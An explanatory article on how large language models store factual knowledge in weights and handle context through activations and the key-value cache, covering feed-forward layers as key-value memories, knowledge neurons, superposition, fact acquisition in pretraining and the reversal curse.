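# How large language models store factual knowledge and handle long-range context

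## Weights, activations and the text in front of the model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. A program picks one, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Chatbots and coding assistants run on these models, nearly all of which use some form of the transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017.

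A large language model keeps information in two places, its weights and its activations. The weights, also called parameters, are numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and stay the same for every input. The activations are vectors (lists of numbers) that the network computes for one particular text. The fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle can be stored in the weights, but what a user typed forty pages earlier in the same conversation is not, and it has to reach the answer through activations. People call both "memory", which causes some confusion, because information enters them in different ways and stays for very different lengths of time.

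### One prompt through the network

This section uses the example prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which is close to one that Meng, Bau and colleagues used in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to study how models recall facts. It uses Llama 3.1 8B for concrete sizes because anyone can download the model and its developer, Meta, published the dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model has about eight billion weights.

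A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the units the model reads and predicts. A token is a word or a piece of one. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and on a sample of English its tokens average 3.94 characters. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. For example, "Colosseum" is four tokens in the larger Llama 3.1 70B (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). If "Needle" splits into "Need" and "le", the prompt has nine tokens.

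The network then looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, to get a vector of 4,096 numbers. At this stage "le" gets the same vector wherever it occurs. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. The embedding vector doesn't encode the token's position, so early GPT models added a second vector that did. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that most current models instead encode position in the attention step, by rotating the vectors that attention compares.

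Next come the layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. A layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each adds a vector to the stream. For any one token position, Meng and colleagues write the whole thing as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the residual stream after layer l, a(l) is what attention adds and m(l) is what the feed-forward layer adds. The feed-forward layer takes h(l−1) + a(l) as its input, so attention acts first. (Both parts also rescale their inputs, which the equation leaves out.)

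Because every step is an addition, the final vector at a position is the embedding plus 64 contributions, two from each layer, and it makes sense to ask how much any one of them pushed the model towards "Seattle". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds to the stream stays available to all later layers, unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

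Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues describe a toy model with no layers, and therefore no attention. It predicts from the current token alone, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". When the current token is "of", it can't tell whether the earlier text mentioned the Space Needle or the Colosseum.

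Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention heads, units that copy information from earlier positions to the current one, weighted by relevance. A head works in a few steps. It multiplies the current position's vector by one weight matrix to get a query, and every available position's vector by two more matrices to get a key and a value. All three are vectors of 128 numbers. The head scores each position j by how well its key matches the query at the current position i, and turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one:

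share(i, j) = softmax over j of ( query(i) · key(j) / √128 )

The head then averages the values according to these shares, maps the result back to 4,096 numbers and adds it to the stream. The query and keys therefore determine how much the head draws from each position, while the values contain the information it draws. At "of", a head might draw mostly from "le" and carry over whatever earlier layers had written there about the Space Needle.

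A mask prevents each position from using information from later positions. The network can therefore use "le" when it processes "of", but what it computes at "le" is the same however the sentence continues.

The feed-forward layer, which papers often call the MLP, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector x by a matrix to get 14,336 numbers, applies a nonlinear function σ that sends many of them close to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 4,096:

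m = W_out σ( W_in x )

Llama uses a variant with a third matrix that acts as a gate. Each of this model's 32 feed-forward layers has three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336. Together they contain 5.6 billion weights, about 70% of the model's total. Their size makes these layers an obvious place to look for facts, and many researchers interpret them as a key-value memory, in which an input pattern (the key) retrieves a vector (the value). These keys and values are different from the ones in attention.

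After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at "of" by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for each of the 128,000 tokens. A final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the fact is in the weights and the layers have retrieved it, "Seattle" gets the highest probability. The network also predicts the next token at every other position, including what follows "The Space". Training uses all of these predictions, but when the model is writing a reply, it uses only the last one to choose the next token.

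### What training sets, and what the prompt supplies

Training starts from random weights and a very large collection of text. At each position the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next. The penalty, or loss, has the same form in nearly every language model; *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) writes it as

loss = −log p( next token | all tokens up to this one )

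If the next token is "Seattle" and the model gave it a probability of one half, the loss at that position is 0.69. If the probability was one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. The training program calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the loss, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The loss formula treats every token the same, whether it is "Seattle" or a comma, and has no separate term for truth or facts. The weights therefore store a fact only to the extent that it helps predict the text.

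Developers then train the model further, such as by using human ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and behaves acceptably. This training changes the same weights again, but the changes stop once developers release the model. For example, telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer.

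Some research systems break this rule. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* adds a small set of "fast" weights to some feed-forward layers and updates them while the model processes its input. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, covers a wider family of methods that write information from use back into the system, by updating parameters or by other means. An ordinary transformer does not do this. According to Lincroft and colleagues, each run has available only the weights and the text in the prompt. Search results, uploaded files and notes saved from earlier chats generally reach the model as text that other software has put into the prompt.

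A model can draw a fact from its weights or from the text in front of it. What it can state from its weights alone is called parametric knowledge. A model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" has used parametric knowledge, since the prompt doesn't mention Seattle. If the prompt is "Marta left her bicycle in Turin. Marta's bicycle is in the city of", the model has to get "Turin" from the first sentence, because its weights hold nothing about this Marta or her bicycle. It still uses its weights to do this, since they contain the matrices that let an attention head find the right word.

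To separate knowledge stored in the weights from information in the prompt, experimenters control what the prompt contains. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trains a model on 20 facts, one after another, and then asks questions without including any of the sentences that state them, so any effect of the training must be in the weights. For comparison, it asks the original model the same questions with the relevant fact included in the prompt.

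*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) studies facts stated in the prompt. Its prompts give relationships such as "Alice has daughter Beth", and some trials replace the names with random three-letter strings, about which the weights can hold little useful information. According to the paper, the network encodes a stated fact in the activations at the words that state it, computes attention keys and values from those activations, and can use the fact later only by retrieving those values.

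The two kinds of fact also differ in how long they last. A fact in the weights is available in every conversation until someone trains the model further or edits it. The model loses the fact about Marta's bicycle when the conversation ends, unless a program saves the text and supplies it again.

### The key-value cache

To write a reply of 500 tokens, the model has to run 500 times, and a simple program would process the whole text again each time. But no position draws on later ones, so adding a token at the end doesn't change the keys and values at earlier positions. Software that runs language models therefore saves them for reuse. This store, the key-value cache, holds the attention keys and values from every layer for every token read so far. (Qin and colleagues call it "key-value memory", the name that other papers give to feed-forward layers.) The software has no reason to save the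 queries, because the network uses a position's query only when it processes that position.

Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the size of the cache for a standard transformer:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers in each key or value, and a 16-bit number takes 2 bytes. Each head stores both a key and a value, so one token takes up 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, in the cache. The cache would be four times as large if each of the 32 attention heads had its own keys and values. Meta let groups of four heads share one set, an arrangement called grouped-query attention, partly to keep the cache small.

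The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. For Llama 3.1 8B it is 131,072 tokens, and the cache for a full window takes 131,072 × 128 KiB = 16 GiB of memory. The weights, which hold everything the model kept from its training, take about 15 GiB (eight billion numbers at 2 bytes each). At 3.94 characters per token, the text that fills the window is about half a million characters, or half a megabyte, so the cache is some 33,000 times larger than the text it was computed from.

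Users can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache, except for any opening text it has in common with others. *MosaicKV* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 8B serving eight requests at once. With 128K tokens each, the caches take 128 GB, eight times as much as the weights. With a million tokens each, a length that leading commercial models accepted by mid-2026, they take 1 TB. Long caches also slow generation, because each new token requires attention over the entire cache. In the same example, attention accounts for 84.7% of the time per token at 128K tokens and 97.9% at a million.

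This memory use has led designers to store less. Raschka's *kv cache calculations* lists 144 KiB per token for Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size and conventional design. The much newer DeepSeek V4-Pro uses about 9.6 KiB per token, not counting the most recent tokens, which it stores separately. It stores less by merging tokens. Some of its layers keep one entry for every 4 tokens, and others keep one for every 128.

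### Reading, patching and editing

Researchers have three main ways to locate a piece of information in a model. The simplest is to read the activations with a probe, a small classifier or linear map trained to predict some property from them. For instance, a probe might predict whether the landmark in a sentence is in the United States, given only the vector at the last token of its name. A successful probe shows that the vector contains the information, but not whether the model uses it, a limit that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes for probing in general.

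To find out what the model uses, researchers have to interfere with it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as replacing some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing how the output changes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying a single vector from the first run into the second changes "Rome" to "Paris", that vector was enough to produce the difference between the two answers. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used on the Space Needle example, is a variant that first damages the input with random noise and then restores one activation at a time.

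A patch lasts for one run and leaves the weights unchanged. Model editing changes selected weights, so that from then on the model states a different fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. Meng and colleagues did this by making a small change to a single feed-forward matrix, a method they call Rank-One Model Editing. Researchers judge an edit by checking whether the model also gives the new answer when the question is reworded, and whether its answers about other things stay the same.

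## How feed-forward layers store associations

The most common account of factual memory places the facts in the feed-forward layers and treats each layer as a key-value memory. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, set out this reading and tested it on a trained model. They write the layer as

FF(x) = f( x Kᵀ ) V

The vector x is the input at one token position. Each row of K is a key, a vector as long as x, and the layer takes the dot product of x with every key. The function f turns negative results into zero, which leaves one coefficient per key. Each row of V is a value, and the layer's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its coefficient:

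FF(x) = Σᵢ f( x · kᵢ ) vᵢ

A key, its coefficient and its value together make up a neuron. Each feed-forward layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons. Unlike attention, the layer has no softmax, so a high coefficient for one neuron doesn't reduce the coefficients of the others.

The formula fits any such layer, including one with random weights, so experiments are needed to determine whether a trained model's keys and values correspond to anything people would recognise.

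### Keys and values in a trained model

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They sampled ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, 160 in all. For each neuron's key, they found the 25 openings of training sentences that produced the highest coefficients. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of the 25 openings.

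The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16 they had more to do with meaning. One key in layer 16 responded to sentences about television shows that had few words in common. Some keys responded to more than one pattern, such as a key in layer 5 that responded to text ending in "press" and to text about the news media. Because the students saw only each key's 25 strongest responses, their descriptions may miss much of what activates a key more weakly.

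Geva and colleagues interpreted each value by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, as though it were the final vector in the residual stream, to get a score for every token. If a neuron associates a pattern with the token that comes next, the highest-scoring token should be the one that followed the text that most strongly activated the neuron's key.

Keys and values almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the agreement rose, but only to about 3.5%. Random guessing over this model's vocabulary of some 270,000 tokens would give 0.0004%, so keys and values are clearly related. Some pairs matched very well, though a strong match can reflect a common phrase rather than a fact about the world. For example, one value in layer 15 favoured the token "part", which was the next token in 92% of its key's top 50 examples, including "owing in large part".

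The low figure counts against the idea that each fact has its own neuron. A neuron that stored the Space Needle's location by itself would pass this test, because its key would respond to the Space Needle and its value would favour "Seattle". Even in the upper layers, only about one neuron in 29 passed, and those include the neuron for "part". But a neuron that fails could still contribute to a fact. The test is strict, since it uses one example and one top token per neuron, and lower layers may write vectors that only later layers can use.

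The outputs of whole layers also suggest that neurons work in groups. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's output ranked first a token that no single neuron's value ranked first. When the layer's top token did match a single neuron's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time.

Newer models also have neurons that people can interpret. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared neurons in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 with the features produced by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into simpler parts. One test measured how well a few neurons or features could detect a property such as sentiment. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons scored 0.876 and the autoencoder features 0.879. But a version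 of the model with random weights scored 0.837, so a high score on this test is weak evidence of what the model stored during training.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind particular facts. They used BERT, a Google model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. It has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. They gave it several prompts for each of 27,738 facts, such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. For each neuron, they raised the activation in steps from zero to its normal value and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer. They kept the neurons that scored highly on most prompts for the same fact, to exclude those that respond only to the wording.

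Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. This number largely reflects their method, since they adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average was between two and five. Their interventions are more informative. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 neurons, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations, so some of these neurons seem to belong to a relation, such as "capital of", rather than a single fact.

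The effects are real but limited. If BERT gave "Dublin" a probability of 0.80, a 29% reduction would leave it at 0.57, which would still make it the most likely answer. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the values of about four neurons to replace a fact, the new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases.

The same search also finds neurons for grammar. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran it on phrases such as "those horses" and found a plural neuron (for "these" and "those") and a singular one (for "this" and "that"). Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can come before a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often comes before a plural one. But zeroing the neurons changed BERT's choice between the correct and incorrect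 phrase in at most 5.2% of cases.

Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns in how tokens are used, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge. The existence of grammar neurons is weak evidence for this, since a single training loss teaches a model both grammar and facts, and one kind of memory could hold both. The small effects and the result for "scattered" are stronger evidence, because they suggest that the neurons track which words tend to occur together and that much of the answer comes from elsewhere in the network.

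A high score may not indicate storage. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the method of Dai and colleagues to 20 prompts at one layer and listed the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. Eight neurons appeared on at least 16 of the 20 lists, although the prompts had different answers, such as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. According to the paper, these neurons push the model towards function words, so they affect whether the model produces a fact but don't store the fact themselves. The test was small and conflicts with the finding from BERT that facts with different relations share almost no neurons, but it does show that a neuron can strongly influence an answer it doesn't store.

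Single neurons may still matter for recognising what a prompt is about. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) found neurons in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B that each respond to a particular named entity, such as a person or place. Suppressing such a neuron made the model lose its knowledge of the entity, and activating it alone was often enough to make the model recall facts about the entity. This held for many entities but not all, and the evidence from other models was weaker. A neuron like this gives access to everything the model knows about the Space Needle, which is different from storing the fact that it is in Seattle.

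### Linear associative memory and interference

If many neurons share the work of storing a fact, the same weights must hold many facts at once. The simplest model of how they could do so is the linear associative memory, which Kohonen described in 1972. In this model a key is the input vector that stands for a fact's subject and relation, and a value is the vector for its answer. One matrix W stores every pair:

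W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

Each term is an outer product, a full matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of the value times the b-th number of the key. Adding a fact changes the whole matrix, so no single weight contains it. To recall a fact, the memory multiplies W by its key. If all keys have length one, the result is

W kᵢ = vᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ( kⱼ · kᵢ ) vⱼ

The first term is the right answer. The second is interference, or cross-talk, from every other fact whose key overlaps with this one.

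Take two facts. The Space Needle has the key (1, 0) and the value (1, 0), which stands for Seattle. The Eiffel Tower has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (0, 1), which stands for Paris. The overlap between the keys is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The matrix is

W = [ 1, 0 ; 0.6, 0.8 ]

with the semicolon separating its rows. Multiplying it by the Space Needle's key gives (1, 0.6), a score of 1 for Seattle and 0.6 for Paris. The answer is right, but the margin is only 0.4. With perpendicular keys it would have been 1.

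If we then add the Louvre, with the key (0.6, −0.8) and the value for Paris, the Space Needle's score for Paris rises to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, because the Louvre's key also has an overlap of 0.6 with the Space Needle's. The score for Seattle is still 1, so the memory now returns Paris for the Space Needle, even though the original fact is still stored.

With only the first two facts, a different choice of W would remove the interference completely. With three, that isn't possible in general, because a two-dimensional space has at most two perpendicular directions. Here the Louvre's key equals 1.2 times the Space Needle's minus the Eiffel Tower's, so any matrix that gives the right outputs for those two also fixes the output for the Louvre.

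Networks get around this limit by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors of length one typically have an overlap of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, and there is room for far more than 4,096 nearly perpendicular vectors. Superposition means representing more features than there are neurons or dimensions, which causes some interference. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied it in small networks in 2022. Superposition works best when few features are active at once. In the example, a detector for the Space Needle's direction reads 0.6 when only the Eiffel Tower is present. If the detector subtracts 0.6 and sets negative results to zero, the false reading disappears, while a real Space Needle still gives 0.4.

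Superposition helps explain why a single neuron can respond to unrelated patterns and why so few neurons match a whole fact. A layer can still store associations despite superposition. Beckmann (2026) points out in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* that a weight matrix can link any input direction to any output direction, whether or not either lines up with a neuron. If facts are stored this way, examining neurons one at a time will reveal only pieces of them.

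### Layers built by hand

Researchers have also tried to set the weights of a fact-storing layer directly instead of training it. This can show how a feed-forward layer could store facts and how many weights it would need.

Suppose there are F subjects and each has one of F possible answers. Each answer takes log₂ F bits to store, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, any method needs at least on the order of F log F weights. Using a separate neuron for each fact takes many more. In Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights, while specifying one token out of 128,000 takes 17 bits. At one fact per neuron, the model's 458,752 neurons could hold fewer than half a million facts, even if they did nothing else. Measurements of trained models suggest that their capacity grows at the optimal rate, which storing each fact in its own neuron can't achieve.

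Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, reach that rate by compressing the answers. They give each answer a short code, produced by multiplying a suitable output vector by a random matrix. The first part of the layer turns each key into the code for its answer. They build this part by choosing one matrix at random and solving a system of linear equations for the remaining weights. A final matrix expands the code into a full-length vector that gives the right answer the highest score. The code length needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of answers, because a random matrix roughly preserves the angles between vectors.

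Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, build a layer that is closer to the associative memory above:

FF(x) = B ( Ax ⊙ Gx )

The matrices A and G are random, and the symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number. Like W, B is a sum of outer products, but it pairs each value with the expanded vector Ak ⊙ Gk instead of the key itself. This approximately squares the overlaps between keys. In the example, the overlaps of 0.6 become 0.36, and the Space Needle's score for Paris falls from 1.2 to 0.72, so Seattle again has the highest score.

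For keys and values that point evenly in all directions, Garcia and colleagues prove that the smallest margin of any stored fact is at least

1 − C √( F log F / (m d) )

where C is a constant, d is the length of the vectors and m is the number of neurons. The product m × d is the number of weights in one matrix, so the margin stays positive as long as the number of weights grows in step with F log F.

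| How the layer stores F facts | Weights needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Minimum for any method | F log F |
| One neuron per fact | d × F |
| Nichani, Lee and Bietti, an earlier construction from 2024 | F (log F)¹² |
| Dugan and colleagues | F log F / ρ² |
| Garcia and colleagues, evenly spread vectors | F log F |

ρ measures how easily the answers' vectors can be told apart, and is small when they are crowded together. The constant factors are large. The construction of Dugan and colleagues needs about 20 times as many weights as layers trained in the usual way, and the best version by Garcia and colleagues needs six to ten times as many.

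A transformer can use such a layer, but only under certain conditions. Both groups tested this by freezing a fact-storing layer, placing it in a one-layer transformer and training the rest. The input was a string of filler tokens with one key among them, and the model had to produce the matching value at the end. Dugan and colleagues got above 99% accuracy, and the model still worked when they swapped in a layer with different facts, so the facts came from that layer. But they had to remove the residual connections, make the attention heads copy their inputs unchanged, and alter two other parts. Removing the residual connections is a big change because every layer in an ordinary transformer writes to the residual stream.

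Garcia and colleagues also found that the layers that stored the most facts were harder for the transformer to use, because small changes in their input caused large changes in their output. They connect this to the margin. Attention doesn't pass on an exact copy of the key, and the error grows with the number of filler tokens, so the model often can't retrieve a fact stored with a margin just above zero. When the margins were large enough, their best construction worked inside the transformer with at most three times as many weights as a trained layer.

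These results show that feed-forward layers can store facts very efficiently, but not that trained models store them in this way. Garcia and colleagues prove that a feed-forward layer equals an associative memory built from its own inputs and outputs, once its internal features are rescaled. But the theorem requires only a mild mathematical condition that most layers with random weights would also meet, so it doesn't show what training stores in the layer.

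### Facts in the subject's own vector

The hand-built layers work with fixed input vectors and have to memorise which answer belongs to each. Training a language model also changes these vectors, so a subject's vector could come to contain the answers. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) develops this alternative, in which the feed-forward layer only selects the answer to the question being asked.

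They consider N subjects and R relations, such as birthplace and occupation, with a random answer for each combination. They prove that a one-layer transformer can store all N × R facts with vectors of length

d = 6R log N + 1

and a feed-forward part whose width is of the order of R log N. In their construction, a subject's embedding has one block of numbers for each relation, and each block contains a code for that answer. The relation in the prompt makes the feed-forward layer pass on one block and suppress the rest. Its weights don't depend on the facts, so the same layer would work for any others. Doubling the number of subjects adds a fixed amount to d instead of doubling it.

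This moves the facts into the embedding table but doesn't reduce the total storage. The table has a row for each subject, so it contains on the order of N × R × log N numbers, about what an efficient key-value layer would need for the same facts.

Ordinary training produces a similar solution. With 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, models with trainable embeddings learned every fact once d was at least 128. When Ravfogel and colleagues froze the embeddings at their random starting values, a model needed a d of 512 to learn 16 relations. The trained embeddings hold the answers in superposition rather than in neat blocks, and a separate linear map for each relation can read them out almost perfectly, even for subjects not used to fit the map.

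Ravfogel and colleagues used a transfer test to check whether the feed-forward layer in these models memorises which answer belongs to which subject. After training, they froze the network and drew a new set of random facts. Without further training, they used the linear maps they had already fitted to calculate subject embeddings that would encode the new answers. If the layer had memorised the original pairings, accuracy should have fallen to chance, but the frozen network still answered a substantial share of the new facts correctly. The same procedure gave results near chance in models trained with fixed random embeddings, where the feed-forward and attention weights had to store the facts. How a model stores facts therefore depends partly on which weights training can change.

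The account also leads to a prediction about questions that combine facts, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" To answer a k-step question directly, the known constructions need either a feed-forward layer of width on the order of N × R or embeddings that grow as Rᵏ. If the model writes out each intermediate answer, embeddings of length on the order of R log N + k are enough, because each name it writes gives it access to that person's embedding.

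### Telling the two accounts apart

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same structure in five pretrained models, including Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer they fitted linear maps from the vector at the subject's last token to the output vector for the answer. They scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For facts about people, the average score was 0.44 at the input embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer. The best layer was usually 50% to 80% of the way through the network.

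This result fits both accounts. By the later layers, the subject's vector contains many of its attributes, as the geometric account requires. But much of that information wasn't there at the start. For a name like "Space Needle" it couldn't have been, because the embedding of "le" is the same in every word that contains it. Earlier feed-forward layers working as key-value memories may have added the attributes. A deep model could easily do both, with some layers looking up a subject's attributes and later ones selecting the relevant one.

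Separating these roles would take interventions on a large pretrained model, whereas the causal evidence of Ravfogel and colleagues comes from one-layer models. In a version of their transfer test, an experimenter could rewrite a subject's vector at a middle layer so that it encodes a set of invented attributes, and leave all the later weights alone. If the model then gave the invented birthplace, occupation and language when asked for each, the later layers would be selecting from attributes already in the vector. To test for lookup, the experimenter could block the output of individual feed-forward layers at the subject's position. Certain layers would be supplying the birthplace if it became readable only after them, and if blocking them removed it from both the vector and the answer even though the vector going in still identified the person.

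A model's mistakes could provide further evidence of how it stores facts. When Ravfogel and colleagues made the vectors too short to hold all the facts, 78% to 84% of the errors in most of these models were answers to a different question about the same subject, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. In a model with fixed random embeddings, the share was 39%, compared with 84% in a model of similar accuracy without them. A pretrained model that stores facts geometrically should therefore tend to mix up one person's attributes, for example by giving the city where someone worked as their birthplace. This is harder to test with real facts, because people often work where they were born, and a model that had stored neither fact might guess the same city.

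## How facts get into the weights, and how many fit

Training adds a fact to the weights gradually. Chang, Park and colleagues studied this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024). They used OLMo, an open model whose developers published checkpoints (copies of the weights) from many stages of training. The researchers resumed training from several checkpoints and inserted invented passages into the text, including one about the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or reworded. At each step, the researchers measured the log probability of key phrases about the invented facts.

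The probability jumped after each appearance, then fell back while the model trained on other text. It usually didn't fall all the way, so the gains added up over ten appearances. After the last one, the share of the gain that the model kept fell roughly in line with the logarithm of time:

kept(t₁) − kept(t₂) ≈ a log( t₂ / t₁ )

Here t₁ and t₂ are two times since the peak, counted in training steps. Each time the number of steps doubles, the model loses the same share of the original gain, so forgetting is fast at first and then slows down. At a middle checkpoint of the 7-billion-weight OLMo, the constant a for the original wording was 0.25 after identical repeats and 0.21 after reworded ones. Identical repeats produced larger jumps, but faster forgetting had removed most of that advantage by the end of the experiment.

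The 7-billion-weight model gained more from each appearance of a fact than a 1-billion-weight version did. But a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per appearance than one trained on 170 billion. More training text therefore seems to help by repeating more facts often enough for the model to learn them, rather than by increasing how much it learns from each appearance.

### Why recall appears late

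OLMo could already recall facts when these experiments began. A model trained from random weights learns almost nothing about individual people or places at first. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on biographies of invented people, each with a name and six attributes, such as birthplace and employer. They tested it on new sentences about the same people, so that reciting a training sentence wouldn't help.

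In a brief first phase, the model learned which answers are possible for each attribute and how common they are. Its performance then plateaued for a long time at the best level possible without information about individuals. It began to link names to attributes only after this plateau. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people.

Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to attention. When the model fails to predict "Shanghai" as someone's birthplace, the error arises just before "Shanghai", but the layers that need to change process the person's name, several tokens earlier. The correction can reach those layers only through attention heads that attend to the name. Until those heads form, training spreads much of the correction over irrelevant words.

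To test this explanation, the researchers saved one model's attention shares at different stages of its training and imposed them on a new model throughout its training. The new model had no plateau when the shares came from after the first model's plateau. When they came from very early in training, it learned more slowly than it did with an untrained model's shares. Early in training, the attention heads had concentrated on words that indicate the kind of attribute and attended less to the name.

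The plateau was also shorter when a few people appeared much more often than the rest, presumably because the attention heads that form for them also work for everyone else. But the model learned the less frequent people more slowly. Changing the mixture during training worked better than any fixed mixture.

Large models also learn some kinds of fact later than others. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested 40 early checkpoints of OLMo-7B on 160 facts. The model reached 80% accuracy on facts about places after about 100 billion tokens, but needed about 290 billion for facts whose answer is a person's name. By then the right name was usually among its top ten candidates, so the remaining difficulty was ranking it first. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that people are harder to tell apart because the training text contains more prominent people than prominent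 places.

### Memorised but not answerable

A model can recite a sentence perfectly and still fail to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, always in that order. After training a model on the biographies, they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions and answers about half the people and tested it on the other half.

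When the training text had only one biography per person, the model predicted the first token of each attribute in that text more than 99% of the time but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A larger model, with 682 million weights (nearly 7,000 per person), also failed on the test questions after 1,350 passes over the text.

Probes showed why. At the end of a person's name, a probe identified the employer about as often as guessing would, and its accuracy stayed near 2% until the token just before the employer, where it rose to nearly 100%. The model had learned to predict the employer from the whole series of facts before it. This gives the same low training loss as linking the employer directly to the name, but a question such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" supplies only the name. Birth dates were the exception, with 33% accuracy at the name, because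 they came straight after it.

Varied text prevents the problem. Training on five differently worded biographies per person raised accuracy to 41%. Shuffling the sentences five times without rewording them raised it to 70%, and doing both raised it to 96.6%. Probes could then recover all six attributes almost perfectly before any appeared in the biography. In shuffled text, no single fact reliably precedes the employer, so the person's name becomes the most dependable clue.

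It also matters when the model sees questions and answers. When the original training text included them for half the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Adding varied biographies for some people also improved answers about people who had only one. This may explain why OLMo, which had already trained on a great deal of varied text, improved on paraphrases even when Chang and colleagues repeated a passage word for word.

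### The reversal curse

Rewording a fact in the training data may not help a model answer the reverse question. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When asked who composed Abyssal Melodies, the models gave Hawthorne's name no higher a probability than a random name. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

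The training loss explains much of this. For a sentence of the form "A is B", it rewards predicting B from A, but it rewards predicting A only from the text before A. The attention mask prevents anything the network computes at A from depending on B, so no part of the loss rewards producing A when given B.

The linear associative memory shows what this does to the weights. Storing the sentence adds the term v_B k_Aᵀ to the matrix W. If the model later looks up B, this term contributes

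v_B k_Aᵀ k_B = ( k_A · k_B ) v_B

which is at most a weak copy of B's own value. To get A, the matrix would need a separate term, v_A k_Bᵀ, and training adds that when a text gives B first. The result is similar if facts are stored in the subject's own vector. Hawthorne's vector would come to contain the composition, while the vector for "Abyssal Melodies" would contain nothing about Hawthorne. Real networks share weights in more complicated ways, so this is a simplification.

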